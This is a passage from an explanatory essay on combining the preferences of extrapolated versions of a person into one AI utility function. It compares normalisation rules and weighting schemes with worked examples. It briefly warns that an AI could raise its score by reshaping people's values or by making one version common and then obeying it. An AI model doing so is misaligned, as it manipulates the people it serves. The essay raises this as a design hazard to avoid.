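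The betting interpretation suits two countries negotiating over a shared AI, which is the kind of case Critch had in mind. It suits versions of one person less well, because they never meet to make an agreement, and we would need a reason why the landowner's fate should depend on a bet that no actual person made. The problem shrinks as the AI shares what it knows, because versions that make the same predictions keep their starting weights. The result doesn't determine those starting weights. Critch points out that a policy that serves one party and completely ignores the other is still Pareto optimal.

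## Putting different utility functions on one scale

Aneri's choice between police work and conservation work depends on the units used for each self's utilities, as well as on the weight each self gets. Pettigrew gives police work a utility of 3 for her present self and 10 for the police officer she would become. Conservation work would leave her values unchanged and has a utility of 5 at both times. If her present self has weight α and her future self has weight 1 − α, police work scores 3α + 10(1 − α), which is more than 5 whenever α is below 5/7. Halving all the future police officer's utilities changes none of her preferences, but police work then scores 3α + 5(1 − α), which is below 5 for any positive α. With equal weights, Aneri should therefore choose police work on the first scale and conservation work on the second.

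A normalisation is a rule for fixing the units of utility functions. Most normalisations rescale every function so that some feature, such as the gap between its highest and lowest values, is the same size in all of them. To compare the rules, suppose there are four options, w, x, y and z. Version A rates them (1, 0, 0, 0) and has a weight of 0.48, and version B rates them (0, 1, 1, 0) and has a weight of 0.52.

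### From worst to best

Range scaling gives each version's worst option 0 and its best option 1:

$$u'(o) = \frac{u(o) - u_{min}}{u_{max} - u_{min}}$$

The ratings of A and B already run from 0 to 1, so the rule leaves them unchanged. Option w scores 0.48, while x and y each score 0.52, so the AI picks x or y. The rule is attractive because no version can add more than its own weight to an option's total. One might also think that the meaning of utility implies that my worst outcome is as bad for me as yours is for you.

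Pettigrew rejects that idea with the case of Michael, who keeps imagining worse tortures that the people he loves might suffer. Each new torture becomes his worst outcome and takes the value 0, which raises his utility for everything else, including a lemon ice cream, even though he likes ice cream no more than before.

The same effect can reverse a decision. If A has a weight of 0.6 and B has 0.4, w beats x by 0.6 to 0.4. Now suppose there is a fifth option, v, which A rates at −9 and B at 0. A's ratings now run from −9 to 1, so rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 gives w a value of 1, v a value of 0 and the other three 0.9. The total for w is still 0.60, but x gets 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94. The decision changes from w to x only because A strongly dislikes an option that nobody would choose.

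Range scaling also gives extra weight to black-and-white values, as William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord argue in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They write mainly about people who are unsure which moral theory is correct, but they think their arguments also bear on comparisons between people. In their example, Sophie has 1% confidence in a theory that forbids all lies, and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. The first theory sorts almost every act into permitted or forbidden, so a lie is at the bottom of its range. Range scaling then treats the lie as being as bad on the first theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the second. Under range scaling, Sophie should not lie, even if her confidence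 in the strict theory were 0.000001%.

### Equal spread

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer to equalise the variance, a standard measure of how widely numbers spread around their average. If option o has probability q(o) and m is the average utility, the rule divides each function by its standard deviation, the square root of the variance:

$$u'(o) = \frac{u(o)}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\sum_o q(o)\,(u(o) - m)^2}$$

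With four equally likely options, A's ratings have an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, while B's have an average and standard deviation of 0.5. Dividing each rating by its owner's standard deviation turns A's 1 into 2.31 and B's 1s into 2. With the original weights, w scores 0.48 × 2.31 = 1.11, and x and y each score 0.52 × 2 = 1.04, so the AI now picks w. A's ratings vary less than B's because A cares about only one option in four, so the division increases A's ratings more.

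The argument for this rule starts from a principle of "equal say", which holds that versions with equal weights should have equal influence on the decision. Each utility function is treated as a point with one coordinate for each option, as in Harsanyi's proof. A version that rated all the options alike would have no influence, because it would add the same amount to every option's total. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore measure a version's influence by the distance from its point to the nearest point that has the same value on every coordinate. With ordinary straight-line distance, this is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal influence means equal variance. They admit that straight-line distance is not obviously the right choice. If distance means the largest difference on any single coordinate, the same argument supports range scaling, and if it means the sum of the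 differences, the argument supports equalising the average distance from the median.

The three researchers have another argument, based on voting power. Suppose we don't know how the weight will be divided among the versions, and we add a tiny amount to one of them. If we require that the added weight have the same chance of changing the decision whichever version receives it, we should equalise the average gap between two randomly chosen options. If we instead require that it bring the same expected gain to whichever version receives it, measured on the scale we are using to decide, we should again equalise variance. The researchers think the size of the gain should count as well as its chance, and they favour variance because both this argument and the earlier one support it in what they consider their most natural form. They compare it only with other statistical rules, so they haven't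 shown that it is better than a real comparison of how much people care, if we could make one.

Variance scaling limits the effect of outlandish options only if they have low probabilities. In the earlier example with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and the unwanted option v, if all five options are equally likely, A's rating of −9 raises A's standard deviation to 3.72, and x wins by 0.82 to 0.16. If v has a probability of one in a thousand and the others share the rest equally, w wins by 1.15 to 0.80. Michael's nightmares would therefore barely reduce his influence as long as the AI gave them low probabilities.

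But with probabilities, the AI's choice can depend on whether it lists duplicate options separately, as Stuart Armstrong, an AI researcher who worked on these rules with the other three, explains in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*. Neither version in our example distinguishes x from y, which could be two plans for a park that differ only in the colour of the benches. If we take y off the list as a duplicate, A and B each favour one option in three, so their spreads are equal and B's larger weight determines the choice. With the original weights of 0.48 and 0.52, x now beats w by 1.10 to 1.02. Letting duplicates share one option's probability would prevent this, but the AI would then need to know which differences matter to anybody before it could set the scale.

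Armstrong has a related worry about irrelevant information. He applies the rules to policies, which are complete plans for what the AI will do in each situation it might meet. Suppose there are two possible situations, equally likely, and A cares only about what the AI does in one while B cares only about the other. Suppose also that in A's situation the AI first notices whether a document is in black or blue ink. A random policy now makes a separate choice there for each colour, and good and bad choices partly cancel out. This cuts A's standard deviation by a factor of about 1.4, so the rule multiplies A's utilities by 1.4 times as much as before, although nobody cares about ink. Range scaling avoids both problems, because duplicates and irrelevant facts don't change the utilities of the best and worst policies. Armstrong concludes that the project failed in one sense, since no rule was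 better than the others in every way, and that the crudest rule has the best formal properties.

### From average to best

The rule that appeals most to Armstrong himself divides by the gap between the average option and the best one:

$$u'(o) = \frac{u(o)}{u_{max} - m}$$

The average is what a version could expect if the AI acted at random, and the maximum is what it would get if the AI worked for that version alone. He thinks the job of an agent with a single utility function is to move from the average to the maximum. The worst outcome plays no part in that job, and he worries that a rule that uses it is open to extortion.

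In our example the gap is 0.75 for A and 0.5 for B, so x and y win by 1.04 to 0.64. But the rule treats liking and disliking differently. Suppose version C rates the four options (0, 1, 1, 1), so that C hates w as much as A loves it. C's average is 0.75, so its gap to the best option is 0.25. The rule therefore multiplies C's utilities by 4 and A's by 1.33. With equal weights, a version that wants to avoid one option has three times the influence of a version that wants to obtain it. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reject the rule for this reason. They also reject the rule that uses the gap between the average and the worst option, which has the opposite bias.

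The table gives the result of each rule for the original A and B, with the four options equally likely.

| What the rule equalises | A's ratings multiplied by | B's ratings multiplied by | Total for w | Total for x or y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap from worst to best | 1 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Variance | 2.31 | 2 | 1.11 | 1.04 |
| Gap from average to best | 1.33 | 2 | 0.64 | 1.04 |
| Average gap between two random options (repeats allowed) | 2.67 | 2 | 1.28 | 1.04 |
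| Average distance from the median | 4 | 2 | 1.92 | 1.04 |

To win, A would need a weight above 0.5 under range scaling, above about 0.46 under variance scaling, and above 0.6 under the average-to-best rule. The choice of rule therefore matters as much as many disagreements about weights.

### Which options set the scale

Any of these rules can set the scale using only the options in the current decision, or using the options in every decision the AI might ever face. The first approach is easier, but it produces circular choices. With only two options, every rule in the table gives each version's preference the same size, so the decision becomes a weighted vote. Suppose three equally weighted versions rank the options w-x-y, x-y-w and y-w-x. Two of the three prefer y to w, two prefer x to y, and two prefer w to x. An AI that started with w would swap it for y, then y for x, and then x for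 w. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prove that every statistical rule produces circular choices if it resets the scale for each decision.

Resetting the scale for each decision also removes information about how much is at stake. Suppose the AI makes three yes-or-no decisions for three equally weighted versions. With each "yes", one version loses 10 and the other two gain 1 each, and the loss falls on a different version each time. If the AI resets the scale for every decision, "yes" wins each time by two votes to one, and every version ends up 8 worse off than if the answer had always been "no". In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson argues that several methods for handling moral uncertainty without comparing theories, including variance normalisation, can prescribe a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory. In the three-decision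 example, using a single scale for all decisions solves the problem because it keeps the loss ten times as large as each gain.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore fix the scale over all the decisions that might arise, weighted by how likely each was before the decision-maker learned anything. They use these starting probabilities so that the scale doesn't change as evidence comes in. The drawback is that the AI must know roughly where each option falls among all the options it could ever have faced. They reply that they are describing the right answer, and that finding a usable procedure is a separate problem. This reply is less helpful to an engineer. However, a commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that an AI can at least estimate a variance by sampling, whereas it may have to search an impossibly large space to find a best and a worst policy.

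Different people also start from different probabilities. The three philosophers answer that combining people's preferences requires shared probabilities anyway, as the case of Maura and Noni showed. An AI could impose its own probabilities, but its guesses about which options will arise would then partly determine how much influence each person has.

### One scale for everybody

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) describes an AI for all of humanity that uses a form of range scaling. One program observes people for a set period and learns a model of the world, including a model of each person, but takes no actions in the world. A second program uses the model to choose actions. Each simulated person explores a possible future through pictures and sound and rates it between 0 and 1, and the program averages the ratings. Parents or guardians answer for small children. The simulated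 people have the values that people hold at the time of the decision, because an AI that used the ratings of people in the future it was evaluating could raise its score by changing those people.

Hibbard concedes that "no rigorous basis exists for simply adding numerical utility values". He adds them because the alternative he sees is an AI that serves one person, which would make that person a dictator. He compares limiting ratings to between 0 and 1 to the principle of "one person, one vote", and expects averaging to smooth out inconsistencies in individual answers. His method does not stretch each person's ratings to fill that range, so someone whose answers all lie between 0.4 and 0.6 can move the average only a fifth as far as someone who uses the whole scale. His final version also passes each rating through a curve that gives more weight to improvements for discontented people. The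 zero point then matters as well as the unit, because a gain of 0.1 counts for more at the bottom of the scale than at the top.

Range scaling gives people a reason to exaggerate. In the land example, A rates the wilderness 1, the city 0 and the mixture 0.6, while B rates them 0, 1 and 0.6. If A has a weight of 0.45 and B has 0.55, honest ratings give the mixture a total of 0.6 and the city 0.55, so the AI chooses the mixture. If B instead claims to value the mixture at 0, the mixture's total falls to 0.27 and the AI chooses the city, which B prefers.

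Variance scaling penalises exaggeration to some extent, because pushing ratings to the extremes increases their spread and so reduces the multiplier. Here the penalty is too small to save the mixture. B's standard deviation rises from 0.41 to 0.47, and the city still wins with 1.17, against 1.09 for the wilderness and 0.66 for the mixture. Armstrong reports that Cotton-Barratt showed variance scaling to resist this kind of lying in certain circumstances, if the liar doesn't know what the others want, but B does know. The protection also relies on people agreeing about how likely the outcomes are, which real voters seldom do. And a rule that keeps people honest could still lead to worse decisions than one that tolerates some exaggeration. According to Armstrong, no rule that respects unanimous preferences can rule out lying entirely, or ignore irrelevant options, unless it lets one party dictate.

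If an AI read preferences directly from people's brains, people would find it harder to misreport them. But people who knew that an AI would one day extrapolate their preferences could still gain by cultivating extreme views before then.

### The search for a real common unit

All the rules so far give a person who hardly cares about the land as much influence as one who cares about nothing else, if their ratings follow the same pattern. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the scale. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord distinguish three purposes: to describe how the functions really compare, to limit, in fairness, the influence of people with enormously strong preferences, or to reach a fair compromise where no true comparison exists. A statistical rule can serve the last two without measuring how much people care. It is much less plausible as a description, because minds may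 differ in the spread of their desires.

Money could serve as a simple common unit. A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed giving a dollar the same value in every utility function, so that remote nightmare scenarios would no longer affect everyday choices. But this would give enormous influence to a person who hardly cares about money, because everything else they want is worth so many dollars to them. The commenter suggested replacing the dollar with a small share of everything the decision-maker owns, which reduces the problem. *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2009) raises a political version of the objection, that measuring preferences in money favours the rich because an extra dollar usually matters less to them than to the poor.

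Harsanyi looked for the unit in the judgement of a single observer with extended preferences. These rank combinations of an outcome and a person, such as living with the wilderness as version A or living with the city as version B, rather than outcomes alone. The observer imagines having each person's circumstances and tastes, then compares the imagined lives, including gambles between them. Suppose the observer gives 1 to the best life, "wilderness, as A", and 0 to the worst, "city, as A". The observer finds "city, as B" just as good as a 30% chance of the best life and a 70% chance of the worst, so it gets 0.3. In the same way, "wilderness, as B" gets 0.2. A's preference between wilderness and city is then ten times as strong as B's. On this scale B's ratings of wilderness, city and mixture are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.26, and with equal weights the three options score 0.6, 0.15 and 0.43. The AI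 therefore keeps the wilderness, whereas with the original numbers it chose the mixture.

Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, finds two faults in this method. An observer may be unable to take on some features of another person without ceasing to be the same person, in which case the observer cannot imagine being in the other's place. Observers may also prefer a life for reasons unrelated to how well off they would be in it. For example, someone might rather be an honest pauper than a contented swindler on moral grounds, without believing that the pauper is better off.

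Adler replaces empathy with sympathy. His observer cares about the other person and asks what would be good for them, rather than imagining being them. Adler also drops Harsanyi's assumption that all observers would reach the same ranking, and derives comparisons from many sympathetic observers, whose rankings may differ. The result may leave some pairs of lives uncompared, in which case the AI would have a scale for only some decisions.

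A more direct approach is to measure how strongly people feel. Pettigrew argues that the strength of a desire is a real quantity that a utility function measures, roughly as a thermometer measures temperature. A stronger desire brings stronger hope, deeper disappointment and a willingness to take greater risks. He quotes Harsanyi's example of a person who risks their life to escape a despotic government that has excluded them from university. But the risk shows only how much the education matters to that person compared with staying alive. Someone who valued their own life less might take the same risk to satisfy a weaker desire.

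Comparing how strongly people feel hope and disappointment might work better, especially if an AI could examine their brains. But extrapolation complicates the comparison. A version of Fred with more self-control may feel less agitation about everything while caring just as much, so an AI that measured agitation would give the calmer Fred too little influence.

### Are versions easier to compare than strangers?

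Pivato gives some reason to think that people can make at least limited comparisons between minds. People remember their past selves and choose between future ones. Someone can judge that they were happier at university than at school, or that they would enjoy learning the piano more now than they would have as a teenager. Anyone deciding whether to start psychotherapy or take an addictive drug is comparing lives in which they would have different desires.

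Pettigrew is more cautious. He notes that the hard cases are those in which it is difficult to imagine one's future self, such as becoming a parent, which the philosopher L. A. Paul argues is impossible to imagine beforehand. He also rejects using two outcomes as fixed points on the grounds that each has the same value to a person before and after a change. Aneri may think she likes chocolate ice cream as much as ever after becoming a police officer, but the outcome "eating chocolate ice cream" includes the rest of her life, which she now values differently. At most, the difference in value between eating chocolate and eating vanilla has stayed the same.

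An unchanged gap fixes the unit but not the zero point. Pettigrew needs both, because Aneri's choice determines which future self will exist. Adding 5 to all the utilities of her police self would raise the score of police work and leave conservation work where it was. He solves this with what he calls matching intervals. The person finds two outcomes o₁ and o₂ such that the gap between them, as valued now, equals the change in the value of o₂ over time:

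$$U_0(o_1) - U_0(o_2) = U_0(o_2) - U_1(o_2)$$

Here U₀ is the present self's utility function and U₁ the future self's. Suppose Aneri's U₀ is 3 for police work and −4 for police work with a miserable commute. If she judges that becoming her future self would raise the value of police work by as much as the commute would now lower it, then U₁ for police work is 3 + 7 = 10. Suppose her U₀ is also 5 for conservation work and 9 for the same work with a splendid salary. If she judges that becoming her future self would lower the value of conservation work by as much as the salary would now raise it, then U₁ for conservation work is 5 − 4 = 1. Two such values fix the unit and zero point of U₁.

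This method is easier for Aneri than judging the absolute strength of her desires, but she still has to compare a change over time with a difference she feels now, and she could get it wrong. An AI that combines extrapolated versions may have an easier task. If every version counts no matter what the AI does, adding a constant to one version's utilities raises the total for every option equally, so the AI only has to match the units. It could do that with one gap that two versions value equally, such as the gap between chocolate and vanilla. However, A and B are alternative developments of one person, so neither remembers being the other. The AI would have to link them by comparing each with the present person. This is reasonable after a week of extra thought, when most tastes will have stayed the same. After a thousand years of growth, the present person may be no easier to compare with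 A than a stranger.

Fairness also matters less between versions of one person than between people. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord discuss the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, and that a theory according to which little is at stake should therefore have little influence. A possible self may have no complaint either, as with Diamond's coin toss. If so, when A cares intensely about the land and B is nearly indifferent, the AI can take that difference into account. Between two living people, an equal say protects the one with weaker preferences from the one with stronger preferences.

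Exact comparison may not be necessary. Pivato points out that if Zara and her family are safe and healthy while Juan and his are suffering in a concentration camp, we can say who is better off without measuring either of them precisely. He shows that even with rough comparisons like this, we can rank many more options than we can by unanimous preference. Despite his doubts about the theory, Armstrong takes a similar view of the practical problem. He proposes scaling the utilities in some way that isn't too unreasonable, adding them up, and choosing the option with the highest total.

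The land example shows when this is enough. Suppose A and B have equal weights, and one of B's units is worth s of A's. The wilderness, the city and the mixture then score in proportion to 1, s and 0.6 + 0.6s, so the mixture wins whenever s is between two thirds and one and a half. An AI that knew only that the two versions cared about equally strongly, to within a third, could safely choose the mixture. Without the mixture, the choice between wilderness and city would depend on whether s was above or below 1, which that rough estimate could not settle.

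## What the weights could mean for versions of one person

Even when versions A and B share a scale, the AI has to decide how much each one counts. In the land example, the AI creates the mixture if A's weight, p, is between 0.4 and 0.6, keeps the wilderness for A if p is higher, and builds the city for B if p is lower. The arithmetic is the same whatever p means, but anyone who sets p at 0.7 has to explain where the number came from, and its meaning affects what the AI should do before it acts.

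### One right version, or several legitimate ones

The simplest interpretation is that p is the probability that A is the correct extrapolation. The weighted sum is then an ordinary expected value, and p changes with the evidence. If the AI starts with p at 0.5 and then finds something in the person's brain that is three times as likely if A is correct as if B is, p rises to 0.75 and the AI should keep the wilderness.

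While p is still 0.5, the AI has a reason to investigate before it acts. If it acts now, its best option is the mixture, worth 0.6. If it first found out for certain which version is correct, it could give that version its first choice, worth 1. It could therefore give up to 0.4 in money, effort or delay to find out. The AI also has a reason to keep its options open. Turning a wilderness into a city is much easier than the reverse, so it might do best to leave the land alone while it investigates.

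Now suppose that A and B are equally legitimate developments of the person, and no further fact would make either a mistake. A weight of 0.5 is then a share in a compromise. The AI still chooses the mixture, but it would gain nothing by delaying to investigate which version is correct. At a weight of 0.7 for A, the AI keeps the wilderness and B gets nothing. If 0.7 is a probability, B is probably an error in the extrapolation, but if it is a share, B can complain that it is a legitimate version with 30% of the weight and received none of what it wanted.

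The AI may not know which situation it is in. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that exactly one version is correct, with A and B equally likely, and a 50% chance that both are legitimate and deserve equal shares. The weights are still equal and the mixture is still worth 0.6. An investigation that revealed which case holds, and which version is correct if only one is, would lead to an outcome worth 1 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. The average is 0.8, so the investigation is now worth only 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

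Whether there is a correct version depends partly on why the AI is unsure. If it has a precise definition of extrapolation and hasn't finished the calculation, there is an answer and p can be a probability. It is harder to treat p as a probability if the AI is unsure about the definition itself. *A brief tutorial on preferences in AI*, the LessWrong post that prompted the exchange about weighted averages, mentions two algorithms that Nielsen and Jensen published in 2004 for learning from inconsistent behaviour. They treat the inconsistencies as noise, or random deviations from one underlying "true" utility function. The post contrasts this with findings from neuroeconomics that at least three systems in the brain value a person's options, and that only one of them resembles a true utility function. If the systems value the options differently, an algorithm that treats two of them as noise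 gives those two a weight of zero without establishing that they are wrong.

More observation would not necessarily help. Armstrong relies on a result that behaviour alone can never establish an agent's preferences, even if we favour simple explanations. Someone who keeps losing at chess may want to win and play badly, or may want to lose and be good at losing. To tell these apart, the AI needs an assumption about how the person makes mistakes, and the probabilities it calculates are only as reliable as that assumption.

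Instead of relying on facts about the person, the weights could rely on some values being objectively correct, so that p is the probability that A's values are the right ones. Pettigrew rejects this approach because it requires a single correct set of utilities, an assumption he finds implausibly strong. A more modest view is that some values, such as a love of cruelty, are mistaken, while many others are acceptable. An AI could use this view to exclude some versions of the person, but it would still need another way to divide the weight among the rest.

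### Counting possible lives

An AI could instead simulate many ways the person's life might go and count how many lead to each version. If 700 of 1,000 simulated lives lead to A, A gets a weight of 0.7. This method doesn't require one version to be correct, so it can be used even when the versions differ only by chance.

The result depends on which lives the AI simulates. Suppose people like the landowner become A 90% of the time if they first hear the case for conservation, and become B 90% of the time if they first hear the case for housing. If half the simulations begin with each case, A's weight is 0.5 and the AI creates the mixture. If three quarters begin with conservation, A's weight is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and the AI keeps the wilderness. The way a programmer set up the simulations has changed the decision, although nothing about the landowner is different.

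The programmer could use the order in which the landowner would probably hear the arguments in real life. But then a version gains weight from whatever makes it common, including advertising and social pressure. Pettigrew cites evidence that police training makes people value conformity more, and that the job does not just attract people who already do. In a town where the police were the main employer, conformist versions of a resident would get more weight because of the local job market. An AI that could influence people's lives could make one version more common and then count its own influence as a reason to obey that version.

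### Past, present and future selves

Pettigrew discusses weights for the selves a person has at different times of life. He finds very few rules that a rational person must follow in setting these weights, and he thinks the few constraints he accepts are closer to moral requirements. He mainly offers considerations that people might find useful in setting their own. Most of these come from the philosopher Derek Parfit's claim that what often matters between two selves is how strongly they are connected, for example by shared memories and values, rather than whether they belong to the same person.

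Pettigrew shows that giving each self equal weight can favour adapting to oppression over fighting it. Suppose someone with one past, one present and one future self lives in an oppressive society. If they campaign against the oppression, things improve a little, their values stay the same, and all three selves rate the result at 4. If they learn to love the oppression, the past and present selves rate the result at 2 and the future self rates it at 9. With equal weights, campaigning averages 4 and adapting averages about 4.33. Pettigrew finds it intolerable that anyone should prefer to adapt when they could have improved the society.

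We could give no weight to a future self with monstrous values, but he notes that this would not cover milder cases, where we would say someone had sold out. Giving the present self more weight helps with both. If the present self gets half the weight and the others a quarter each, adapting falls to 3.75. This problem is more serious for an AI than for a person, because an AI might be very good at changing people's values, and creating easily satisfied people could be the easiest way to raise the total.

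Aneri's choice of career has the same structure. In a second set of numbers from Pettigrew, Aneri's past and present selves rate police work at 2, while the police officer she would become rates it at 18. Every self rates conservation work at 6. Police work has the higher weighted sum only if the future police officer's weight is above (6 − 2)/(18 − 2), or one quarter. With equal weights of a third, Aneri should join the police, but a modest reduction in the future self's weight could reverse the decision.

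Parfit's idea gives a reason for such a reduction. You will probably share fewer memories and beliefs with yourself in forty years than with yourself next week, so you might reasonably care less about that later self. The philosopher Arif Ahmed objects that someone who discounts the future this way may prefer one option now and another later, and so make a series of choices that leaves them worse off than a different series would have. Pettigrew agrees that this can happen but denies that it makes the person irrational. Such reversals could still be expensive for an AI that manages land for centuries. If the AI recalculated the weights every year from the standpoint of the person's current self, it might pay to clear a forest and later pay to replant it. Fixing the weights at one date would prevent this, but it would permanently favor the self who existed on that date.

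Another question is whether a person's past selves should get any weight. Richard Brandt, one of the founders of full-information theories, thought it would be strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew disagrees, and gives the example of Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician but now wants to study physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place. Suppose her earlier selves gave up evenings with friends to study, so that she would have a good choice of careers, and expected nothing in return. Pettigrew argues that she then owes their preferences some weight, and more weight the more they gave up. This argument can't help us divide the weight between A and B, because neither has ever existed or sacrificed anything. It might support giving some weight to the landowner's actual earlier selves, whom an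 extrapolation from the present leaves out.

Not every change of mind calls for new weights. Bill, another of Pettigrew's examples, has been a committed atheist all his life but wants a priest when he is dying. Pettigrew suspects that Bill still has his old values and is tempted to act against them out of terror. If so, an AI that extrapolated Bill's preferences from his last hour would need to recognise that his request came from fear, rather than give extra weight to his past.

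### Closeness to the present self

Pettigrew also proposes that, other things being equal, a self should have more weight the closer its values are to the present self's. He would measure closeness by comparing their utility functions only on outcomes that the present self thinks could result from the decision. For example, when someone is choosing a pension, a future self's opinion of a world in which George Eliot is prime minister should not affect that self's weight.

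In Pettigrew's example, Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give 10% of his pension to effective charities. He wants to sign now, but knows that when he retires he will want his children to have the money. If his future self had a fixed weight, its preference would decide the matter if it were strong enough. Pettigrew points out that if a self's weight falls with its distance from the present self, stronger opposition also reduces the future self's weight, and he concludes that Fernando will sign.

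That conclusion depends on how quickly the weight falls. Suppose Fernando now prefers signing by 2 units and his future self prefers not signing by 98, a gap of 100. If the future self's weight is 1 divided by the gap, or 0.01, and the present self gets the remaining 0.99, the future self contributes 0.98 to the sum against the present self's 1.98, and Fernando signs. If the future self's weight is instead 1 divided by the square root of the gap, or 0.1, it contributes 9.8 against 1.8, and Fernando doesn't sign. Parfit's idea suggests that the weight should fall with distance, but gives no reason to prefer either formula.

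Weighting extrapolated versions by their closeness to the present person creates a larger problem, because extrapolation is meant to let people move away from their present views. The Fred who still hates Steve is closer to the present Fred than the one who has outgrown hatred. Fred after a week of thought is usually closer than Fred after ten years of study, so the weighting favours the versions that have learned least. An AI could avoid some of this by using closeness only to compare versions that have had the same amount of time and information, but the weighting would still favour people's current prejudices.

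### What the present self would endorse

The present person may have views about which version should count. Giang, another of Pettigrew's characters, values seriousness in everything and sees his friends' joking as a waste of time. But he would like to value frivolity slightly more, as his friend Gail does. He wants to become a more playful Giang, even though that version is further from his present self than an unchanged Giang would be. Weighting versions only by their closeness to his present self would therefore leave out his view of which one he should become.

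Endorsement does not convert into weights in any obvious way. Suppose Giang gives a value of 7 to letting the playful version of himself make a decision and 5 to letting the serious version make it. If those are his utilities, he should give the playful version the whole decision, since any lottery between the two is worth less than 7 to him. He has no reason to set the weights in proportion to the ratings, at 7/12 and 5/12. The AI could instead ask Giang how he would like to divide the influence. But he would answer with his present knowledge, and the AI is extrapolating his preferences partly because that knowledge is inadequate. For example, someone raised in a cult might give all the weight to whichever version is most obedient to its leader.

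Pettigrew also thinks that preferences about preferences shouldn't decide everything, because they could then override a person's ordinary preferences. Giang's wish to be more playful is only one of his wishes, and it may be weaker than his love of serious conversation.

Asking the future versions for their approval would be worse, since people often come to approve of whatever made them who they are. Pettigrew's example is Deborah, who has a virus that would give a child conceived now an extremely high chance of developing an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months would remove that risk. If she has the child now, she will love that particular child and be glad she didn't wait. Pettigrew agrees that this is a bad reason not to wait. The gladness comes from one future self comparing both outcomes, but Deborah needs to compare how each possible future self would value the outcome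 it lived with. The two future selves would be equally content, so her present preference for waiting decides the matter.

### Armstrong's synthesis

Stuart Armstrong's proposal takes endorsement into account without giving it a veto. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) introduces it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out an agent's goals from evidence such as its behaviour. The AI does most of this itself, but people supply the assumptions it needs. The proposal uses the person's preferences at roughly one moment, so it doesn't require simulating what the person would become after a thousand years.

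The AI begins with partial preferences, which are comparisons in a person's own mental model that vary one thing and hold everything else constant, such as wishing to be rich rather than poor, or avoiding an alley for fear of a mugging. Each has a weight that reflects how strongly the person feels about it. People have only a few such thoughts at any moment, so the AI also works out what they would think if asked a short question. Armstrong rules out long persuasive conversations because they could create the preferences they were meant to reveal. He also gives less weight to preferences about extreme situations, where familiar concepts may stop making sense.

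The AI then groups similar preferences, extends each group to cover all possible outcomes, puts the results on a common scale and adds them up using the weights. Armstrong expects the sum to produce compromises. For example, someone with both altruistic and murderous impulses might do charity work and play aggressive online games. He thinks preferences about what kind of person to be may be too fragile for a sum, because a large gain elsewhere can make up for losing one of them completely. For these he suggests a smoothed minimum, which depends mostly on whichever preference is least satisfied.

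Preferences about preferences, which Armstrong calls meta-preferences, change the weights. Suppose someone can keep a windfall, give half of it away, or give it all away. These options score 1, 0.7 and 0 on their wish to be rich, and 0, 0.8 and 1 on their wish to be generous. With weights of 3 for wealth and 1 for generosity, the totals are 3, 2.9 and 1, so they keep the money. If they also wish they were more generous, and this doubles the weight of generosity, the totals become 3, 3.7 and 2, so they give half away. A faint wish to be more generous would have changed the weight less and might not have changed the decision. Armstrong says that a weak meta-preference need not override a strong ordinary preference, which answers Pettigrew's worry about a veto.

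This approach replaces the question of how much A and B should count with questions about how strong a person's current feelings are. An AI could at least look for evidence about those. But somebody still has to decide how strongly a meta-preference should affect the weights below it, and Armstrong accepts that some of these choices are arbitrary. He doubts that there is a true utility function to discover, so he describes the final one as something the process constructs. He aims for an adequate result rather than an ideal one, and hopes that many different settings would avoid disaster. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, he applies the procedure to a simple agent with contradictory preferences and suggests that there may be a cleaner way to combine them.

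Some preferences refer to themselves, such as a wish that all simple meta-preferences should count for less. Armstrong deals with most meta-preferences by arranging them in levels, so that each affects only the ones below it, but self-referential preferences don't fit into these levels. He worries more about people's tendency to reject any values that a machine tells them are their own. The method also removes preferences that rest on false beliefs, but it doesn't correct a person's faults. If someone is cruel and doesn't want to change, the resulting utility function will reflect that cruelty.

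### The regress objection

The commenter who welcomed the idea of a weighted sum in the discussion of *A brief tutorial on preferences in AI* also wondered how he could build a system that he trusted to choose among the many possible improved versions of himself. He thought that if he could trust it to do that ethically, he would already have solved the problem of automating ethics, and asked, "What work is left for CEV to do?" Weighting the versions does not avoid this objection. In the land example, a system that sets A's weight at 0.7 has decided to keep the wilderness. If we build another system to check the weights, we need a reason to trust it too.

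The objection has less force when a wide range of weights leads to the same decision. A system that could tell only that A and B deserve roughly equal weight could still safely choose the mixture. A system might also be able to weight the versions without having their detailed views on thousands of outcomes, much as people choose doctors without knowing much medicine. But extrapolated versions have no track record to check, while patients can ask how a doctor's earlier patients fared.

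Armstrong ends the regress by choosing a starting procedure and letting the person's own meta-preferences modify it. The designers' choice of procedure is still an ethical decision, but they can make it openly and limit how much depends on it.

### Letting the versions weight each other

Another way to stop the regress would be to have the versions set the weights themselves. The philosophers Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner developed such a model for groups of people, building on 1974 work by the statistician Morris DeGroot. Each member divides a total weight of 1 among everyone in the group, including themselves, according to how much they respect each person's judgement. Each member then replaces their opinion with a weighted average of all the opinions, using the weights they assigned, and the group repeats this step until the opinions agree.

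For example, suppose A gives a weight of 0.8 to itself and 0.2 to B, while B gives 0.4 to A and 0.6 to itself. At the start, A rates the wilderness 1 and B rates it 0. After one round, A's rating is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and B's is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4. Each later round uses the ratings from the round before.

| Round | A's rating of the wilderness | B's rating of the wilderness |
|---|---|---|
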